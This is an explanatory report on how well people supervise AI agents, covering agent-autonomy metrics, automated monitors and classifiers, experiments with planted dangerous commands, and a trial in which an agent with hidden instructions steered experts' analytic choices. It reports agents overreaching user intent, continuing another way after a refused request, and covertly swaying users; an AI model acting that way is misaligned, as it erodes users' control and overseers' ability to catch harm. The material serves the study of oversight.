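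The ratio measures activity, since one person can start ten agents with ten short requests. The time agents spend waiting is more informative. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in Claude sessions spent 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Agents evidently still stop for people a good deal, though a session also counts as waiting while its user is away. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether agents' idle time matters to the business.

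Employees can't read everything their agents write, according to estimates that Hochstein sets out, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in the legal and policy group, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. At that speed, 424 hours comes to about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through 9 per cent of it.

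Engineers don't need to read everything agents produce, because much of it is intermediate work and tests can catch many faults. But if they rely on summaries and alerts, those determine what they notice, as they did for the directors of the automated box company. The alerts are not very good yet. One engineer complained that agents' requests for help sound equally urgent whatever the stakes.

Some evidence suggests that quality has held up. According to the Korean summary, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters added far more code. Colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The engineers chose when to adopt, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A low reversal rate is also reassuring only if someone reviews the code closely enough to notice problems.

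Employees are spending more of their effort managing agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent of their interactive Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It includes writing specifications for groups of agents and building tools to monitor them. The median employee also spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains some of that increase, but Wilmers and colleagues suspect that engineers also have more strategic questions to settle with one another. Both changes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that supervision will become a larger part of human work. But employees are handing some of the supervision to agents too. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and agents that review one another's output.

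Anthropic is not a typical employer. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often found AI most valuable after they had reorganised roles and workplaces around it. These companies had chosen to buy Claude and were talking to the firm that sells it, so their accounts may be too positive. The interviews suggest that businesses still include people when they design work, but they didn't measure how many decisions those people make.

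### Research that Claude leads

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research, and they have begun to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of research automation. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the scale as starting at AL0, where AI plays no part, and rising through levels where AI assists and then collaborates. At AL4 the AI leads, completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people only supervise. At AL5 it works with no human involvement.

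Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

To build the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the index weights tasks by human working time. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate the change in what Claude can do, because a task counts in full once Claude does most of it. If many tasks were just short of that point in February, a modest improvement would have pushed them all past it.

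In one example of supervision from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer has formal authority over the one decision that changes the running system, but whether that authority is effective depends on how much the engineer can learn about the repair before answering.

Most supervision across the company is automatic. In August, a monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags around 100,000 conversations a week for further inspection, and roughly 50 of these reach a human reviewer. People see more than those 50, because employees also watch the agents they start.

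### Tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI instead measured how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. It estimates that in October agents finished, without anyone stepping in, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

These figures and Anthropic's 26 per cent measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, including work that people never hand over, and it counts tasks that people supervise. OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that a researcher chose to hand over, and exclude those on which somebody had to help. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's caveat that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have become better at picking tasks that suit agents, in which case success would rise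 even if the agents had not improved.

The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring a model's training, but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for running finished models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, before the October figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. To support this, it shows that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is weak evidence, because a decision that commits a lot of money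 can take only a few words, such as "Run the larger experiment."

Interviews for the November update suggest that this higher level is changing too. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

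The closest thing to an outside check is an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Anthropic's index, where the top level is empty. METR's independence was limited, because Anthropic removed from the published assessment much of the evidence METR found most informative.

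### Work that machines can check and work that needs judgement

Agents need less direction where a machine can check the result. The clearest case is Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, but nobody had put the whole argument into a form that a computer could check until Claude did so in 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days and worked largely autonomously. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents worked under a single researcher.

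One researcher could be enough because the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language designed for writing proofs. A small, well-tested program checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so the researcher doesn't have to read the proof or trust the agents. They only need to confirm that the short formal statement at the top matches Fermat's theorem and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Someone with ordinary training in mathematics and Lean can do that much faster than they could follow the proof.

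People still made the most important decisions. They chose the theorem, and the agents had decades of human mathematics to draw on, including Wiles's argument. But specifying the task took almost no work in this case, because mathematicians had already stated exactly what they wanted.

Even in mathematics, arguments written in prose are less reliable than formal proofs. In October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results produced by AI, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it.

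Software is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a matter of opinion. Tests can show that a program does what they check for, but not that anybody needed it. Anthropic warns that its findings on supervision come mostly from software, where people can run the result and compare versions before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so people there may be slower to reduce their supervision, or may have less reason to feel safe when they do.

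The hardest questions to check are ones like whether a research proposal is any good. No program can check the answer, and finding out may take years of work. OpenAI's researchers were talking about questions like this when they complained about their agents' research judgement.

Anthropic's hiring suggests the same thing. Managers there increasingly value judgement and autonomy over technical expertise, and Hochstein infers from this that agents can't yet replace the judgement of senior engineers. But this is indirect evidence, because hiring preferences don't measure how good the agents' judgement is.

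Research is easier to hand over to AI when the results can be scored. Anthropic had Claude train models on its own to improve their scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and Claude found fixes for all ten. It could use the benchmarks to measure the result of each attempt before trying again. Nobody can score a research proposal that quickly. Christiano's distinction between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't has held up well since 2019.

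The line between the two can shift, however. The State of AI reports that on Anthropic's hardest internal engineering tasks, which have no clear specification, Claude's success rate rose from about 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. Most of that work is debugging, where an agent can test a guess by checking whether the error disappears. A missing specification is therefore less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests, if the agent can check its own success.

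Models also seem to be getting better at some research judgements. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than a person did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. People are still better, according to the same summary, at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. Choosing a next step is a smaller decision than choosing a problem, and its results usually appear sooner, so models may acquire judgement first where feedback is quick, and later, if at all, where it takes years.

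### Lasting and passing needs

People may have to direct an AI system because it would do worse without direction, or because the outcome is supposed to reflect what they want. The second reason, which applied to the meal-kit company, remains even if the system becomes good enough to do well without direction.

Usage records alone can't establish why a user makes 70 per cent of the planning decisions. The agent may have been unable to make them, the user may have cared about them, or the product may have asked the user to decide. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people plan half of a large set of real tasks and agents plan the rest, then have judges compare the results without knowing who had planned which. They would repeat this with each new generation of models. If the human plans stopped producing better results, the need for human ability on those tasks would have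 been temporary. Anthropic suggests an easier sign to watch for. If users' expertise begins to make less difference to success, models are probably supplying the judgement that users now bring.

The lasting need requires a different test, in which the agent's plan is competent but conflicts with something the person cares about and has not mentioned. People who still choose for their own reasons should reject or change such a plan. A trial with analysts, which addresses whether experts still decide for themselves, comes close to this test.

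For now, the trend is clearly towards people directing individual steps less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The 2026 figures on research that Claude leads, and on tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone, show the same trend. There is less evidence on who chooses the goals, and it is more mixed. People still do most of the choosing where anyone has studied it, but neither company has published figures over time that show whether their share is falling.

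Such a series could mislead unless it also covered agents that run with nobody present. Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's work takes place in sessions with a user, who makes 70 per cent of the planning decisions, and the agent plans everything in the other 20 per cent. People then plan 56 per cent of the work. If sessions with a user later shrink to 40 per cent of the work, people plan only 28 per cent, even though a study of those sessions alone would still put their share at 70 per cent.

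## Can a person who approves each action catch the dangerous ones?

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment with dangerous requests planted among ordinary ones. People who had to approve each command refused about one in seven of the dangerous ones. Long before coding agents existed, psychologists and engineers had reasons to expect a low figure.

### Why watching gets worse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator must then judge whether the machine is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the engineers installed the machine to do the job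 better than the operator can. A computer applies its rules faster, and to more factors, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Taking over is also hard, even for operators who have kept up their skills. In manually run plants, operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had time to do this and must act on very little information. A programmer who returns to an agent after an hour has the same problem, because the command on the screen may make sense only to someone who knows the forty steps before it.

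*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norman Mackworth began in 1943 to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made an occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Bainbridge drew on this research to conclude that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval button has the same weakness, because people can press it without reading the command.

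Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes three explanations: attention draws on a limited resource that runs down, control over attention fails and the mind wanders, or people keep weighing the task against something else they could be thinking about. It also reports new studies in which motivation and interest reduced the decline. If that holds for approving commands, someone guarding their own database should stay alert longer than someone guarding a stranger's.

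People watching Mackworth's clock had to notice each signal as it happened, whereas an approval prompt usually waits for a response. But people also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

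Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Even with these added, only about 1 per cent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session they knew was a study, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they believed the patients were real.

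Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. On average, people could still tell targets from other things about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

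A reviewer who demands stronger evidence before refusing a request can miss many more dangerous requests, even if they are just as good at telling dangerous from harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer forms a suspicion score for each request. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 2 for dangerous ones. Refusing everything above 1 stops 84 per cent of dangerous requests and 16 per cent of harmless ones. Refusing only requests above 3 stops 16 per cent of dangerous requests and about 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous, the lower threshold means about 160 needless refusals per thousand requests, and a programmer with work to finish is unlikely to keep that up.

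Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Programmers get similar feedback when they approve a command and it runs without causing harm. Each harmless command probably makes them a little more willing to approve the next one.

### Why people accept what the machine proposes

An approval prompt also contains a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share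 of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment does not measure how any real product performs.

When a system's suggestions have usually been right, people can accept the next one without checking it. Mitchell and colleagues link this to the difference between quick, habitual judgement and slow, deliberate judgement. People use quick judgement for routine decisions and don't easily switch to slow judgement in the middle of a task. They may therefore miss the one dangerous request in a long series, because it looks routine until someone reads it slowly.

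Approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who have to approve many actions in a row, has at least two possible causes. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes them for doctors who receive computer warnings about drugs. Doctors may have too much to process, including separating useful warnings from useless ones, or they may stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described both. One compared clearing warnings to a game of whack-a-mole, and another had read a warning the first time and afterwards just "knew" it was irrelevant.

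Sometimes even an attentive reader can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had told the software to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks ordinary, but it runs whatever code that file contains.

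These causes need different remedies. Showing people fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but would not make an obscure command clearer, and people can still skip a clearer prompt if the last two hundred were harmless. The causes also make a high approval rate hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

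### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic reported the experiment to support a change to Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans would start in "auto mode". In this mode, a classifier (here, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action) handles most of the approvals the software otherwise asks users for.

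Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were in a study and being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

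The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. Adding human approval after the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits both fatigue and the tendency to miss rare targets, and the experiment can't separate the two.

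Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

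Anthropic, which designed the experiment, has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment also used kinds of commands already known to be dangerous, which suits a classifier built to block destructive or irreversible actions. The result is therefore weak evidence about harms that only the user could recognise, such as deleting the "cache" folder that holds the only copy of the web shop's invoices.

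The testers may also have been less careful than owners would be, because they had no data to lose and could reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe to break. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they do at work. The first effect seems likely to be stronger, in which case 13.6 per cent is too low for a programmer working on a live system. But the true figure would have to be more than six times as high for people to match the classifier.

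A catch rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a checker that blocked every action would catch every dangerous one. The August comparison gives no false-alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those 52 cases are a small sample, but they come from real work, and the miss rate is higher than the 11 per cent in the experiment.

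Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who chose manual approval and for what work. The result is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

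### Conditions in which people catch more

Yan (2026) found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Those who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach.

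Several differences could explain the gap with Anthropic's result. Yan's experiment had only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third deserved suspicion. The two experiments also define failure differently. In Yan's, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Yan's measure counts each of those approvals as a miss, even though someone who reads the request and thinks the call is a good idea is using their authority. Without the airport call, these participants blocked 68 per cent.

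In a second group, a model approved eight of the actions itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People still approved 46 per cent of the actions that went too far. People in a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67 per cent of the ones that went too far and reached them. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but this did not make them stricter. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

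The content of the approval prompt seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests whose danger may lie in an earlier step. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor as "report.csv". The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the file was made.

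In one experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43 per cent when they saw the exact details of the action, and to 33 per cent when they also saw the user's original instruction and a log of what the agent had done. A display that used the same facts to state the combined consequence lowered it to 24 per cent. With that display, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

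Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence as well may have helped further, but the plausible range included no effect. Hossain and colleagues also point out that half of their requests were unsafe and that real reviewers would see far fewer, so habit might undo some of the benefit.

### Ten dangerous requests in ten thousand

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would need 100 working days to review them all. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6 per cent, 8.6 of the dangerous requests would go ahead. The figure would be 8.3 at the early-session rate of 17 per cent and 9.5 at the late-session rate of 5 per cent. If people did as well as Yan's first group, 4.0 would go ahead, but that group was looking for something hundreds of times more common.

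If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 89 per cent of them misses 1.1 on average, or 1.7 at the 17 per cent miss rate from Anthropic's earlier post. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, it also blocks about 40 harmless requests. Answering 10,000 prompts at 16 seconds each would take people about 44 hours.

Now suppose software flags 100 of the 10,000 requests and people review only those, while the other 9,900 go ahead without review. If the flags cover 89 per cent of the dangerous requests, 8.9 of the 100 are dangerous. The share of dangerous requests among those people read rises from 0.1 to 8.9 per cent, which should by itself make the dangerous ones easier to catch. At 33 seconds each, the review takes 55 minutes.

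| How well people review the 100 flagged requests | Share of dangerous ones refused | Dangerous requests that go ahead, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 8.8 |
| Like Yan's participants when a model chose what to show them | 53.9% | 5.2 |
| Like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw the consequences | 75.8% | 3.3 |
| Like the radiologists when half the cases had cancer | 88% | 2.2 |
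| Perfectly | 100% | 1.1 |

If people review as carefully as the testers did, asking them about 100 requests is no safer than asking about all 10,000, though it saves a great deal of time. Any safety benefit depends on people using that time to read the requests. Even perfect reviewers can't get below 1.1, because they never see the dangerous requests that the software missed.

If the software blocked all 100 flagged requests, 1.1 dangerous ones would still go ahead, the same as with perfect reviewers. So people can't add any safety here. They can only release harmless requests that the software would have stopped. Volunteers like those who saw the consequences would release about 78 of the 91 harmless requests, but they would also let 2.2 more dangerous actions through. That is worse than automatic blocking if the danger is a deleted database and the agent can easily find another way to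 do the harmless work, as Anthropic says Claude usually does after a block. It may be better if the blocked request is an urgent repair.

### Machine approval or fewer, larger questions

Anthropic concludes that a classifier should take over most approvals of single actions. The evidence supports this for routine commands and familiar dangers, because the testers' lack of commitment can't easily explain so large a gap. It supports the change much less for people who read everything. Anthropic said earlier that automatic checking is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

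Another conclusion is that software should ask people less often, and about larger choices. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully than commands. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design or have changed their minds, so the rejection rate does not show how many dangerous plans they catch. Anthropic's comparison did not test this by planting dangerous plans. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

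The better argument for larger questions is that people know things a classifier cannot find out. The web shop's programmer may know that somebody once saved invoices in the cache folder. A prompt showing the delete command is unlikely to remind them of this, but a question such as "May I delete everything in this folder? There is no backup" might. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

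The two proposals are compatible and divide the work sensibly. A classifier can screen thousands of commands for recognisable dangers, while the user decides what the agent is for, which losses would be acceptable and what it must leave alone. Hossain and colleagues would also send people the cases that software lacks the evidence to decide, and tell them what evidence is missing. No experiment has yet compared this division of work with the alternatives in long sessions where danger is rare, so the claim that people would answer a few large questions well is still a reasonable guess.

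### Who checks the checker

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system stops working. Operators won't watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time, and adding "alarms on alarms" raises the same question about the added alarms. A person assigned to watch the classifier's decisions would have the same vigilance problem as the observers in Mackworth's clock test, with even fewer signals to detect.

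Random inspection would not help much either. In the example, the classifier allowed some 9,900 requests, of which about 1.1 are dangerous. An auditor who read 500 of them at random would have about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing a dangerous one. Planting known dangers is far more efficient. With about a thousand planted commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, a tester can measure a catch rate of 89 per cent to within two percentage points either way. Evans and colleagues proposed the same method for auditing radiologists. The method tests only for dangers that someone thought to plant, so the auditor also needs reports of harm from real use.

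It matters who plants the test attacks. Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, so the same mistaken assumption could affect both. It paid for some outside testing, including a pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is a better check than a company's own test, but Anthropic commissioned it and published the result. A customer who wants independent assurance would need an evaluator that can choose its own tests and publish failures.

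Users keep much of their formal authority in auto mode. They can return to manual approval or add actions that the classifier must never allow, and an organisation's administrators can switch the mode off. Claude may also ask the user directly after the classifier blocks an action. But users can no longer refuse an ordinary command before it runs. That chance was worth little to someone who approved everything unread, but a careful reviewer loses effective authority and has to know about the new default and change it to regain it. The company that sets the default therefore decides how most people will supervise their agents.

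Even with manual approval, refusing a request may not stop an agent from continuing another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still keeping within the limit they had set.

Claude Code's auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. By then, the user may not have looked at the session for hours. Like the operator Bainbridge described, they have to take over when the process is least normal and they know least about it.

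## Do experts who work with AI still decide for themselves?

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent keep the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumption and a randomised trial that tested it. The experiments on approval prompts planted dangerous commands and counted how many people stopped. That method doesn't work for decisions with more than one defensible answer, because none of those answers is an error. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, instead flipped a coin to decide which answer the agent would favour, and checked how often the experts chose that answer.

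### Four choices and a recommendation

The 50 participants were professional analysts who did causal inference, estimating from data what effect something had. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), all had passed a test on the subject and 90 per cent rated themselves proficient or expert. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. About 40 per cent of its members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and close it otherwise, but had not defined productivity.

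The analysts therefore had to make four choices to produce an estimate, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. They could measure the crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare how enrolled and other farms had changed over time, or compare output levels and adjust for other differences between the farms. They could cover the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and they could weight every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

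Such choices can decide the outcome, even when every figure is correct. In an invented example, the service raises enrolled farms' crop per hectare by 6 per cent and their costs by 4 per cent. Their crop per pound spent then rises by only 1.9 per cent, which is below the board's 3 per cent threshold, so the board should close the service. If the remaining 60 per cent of farms would gain just 1 per cent per hectare, the average gain per hectare across the membership would be 3 per cent, right at the threshold.

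The agent had hidden instructions on which side to take on each choice, decided by a new coin flip for each analyst. It had to bring up the choice and make the best honest case for its side. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could concede if the data clearly contradicted its position.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They agreed with it most often on what to measure (92 per cent) and how to weight the farms (90 per cent), and slightly less often on the method of comparison (82 per cent) and which farms to cover (81 per cent).

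Herdagdelen and colleagues also found that analysts picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option merely to oppose the agent, the coin determined 72 per cent of the choices. The other 28 per cent would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched the agent by chance, so 86 per cent of all choices matched it.

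In 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched sides in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed with them, and in 6 per cent of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued for a different approach on two of the four choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

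The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip determined whether it favoured extending the service or closing it. When it favoured extension, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending the service, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured closure. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if the agent's preference made no difference. By then the analysts had an estimate, and the board's threshold left them little room for judgement.

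But the estimate came from the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, which deserves less weight than one planned beforehand, the four coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reserved only the final decision for a human would therefore have left rather little outside the agent's control.

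### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the others, with average scores of 71 and 73 out of 100. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance.

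The 15 per cent figure is easy to over-interpret, because the analysts had to explain why an option was better, and people convinced by an argument normally repeat it without naming its source. But the answers do show that a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgement, since a reader could not have told from most of them that an agent was involved.

People overlooked such influences long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The asking price swayed both groups' valuations equally, even though the estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted its influence, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

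### Limits of the trial

The trial used one invented task with synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the answer. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience. An agricultural economist with twenty years' experience of yield measures might well have resisted the AI's influence for longer. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but a group of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences.

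The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side. In ordinary use it might present both options, as Claude Code often does when it consults the user, and people might then follow it less. It would still favour some options, though. When the researchers ran an agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from adjusting the analysis to suit results they have already seen. The late registration hardly threatens the main finding, because no reasonable change of method would make a 72-point effect disappear. It calls for more caution about the result on the recommendation, which was borderline anyway. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the approvals experiment, but here it published a result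 that is awkward for a company selling agents to professionals.

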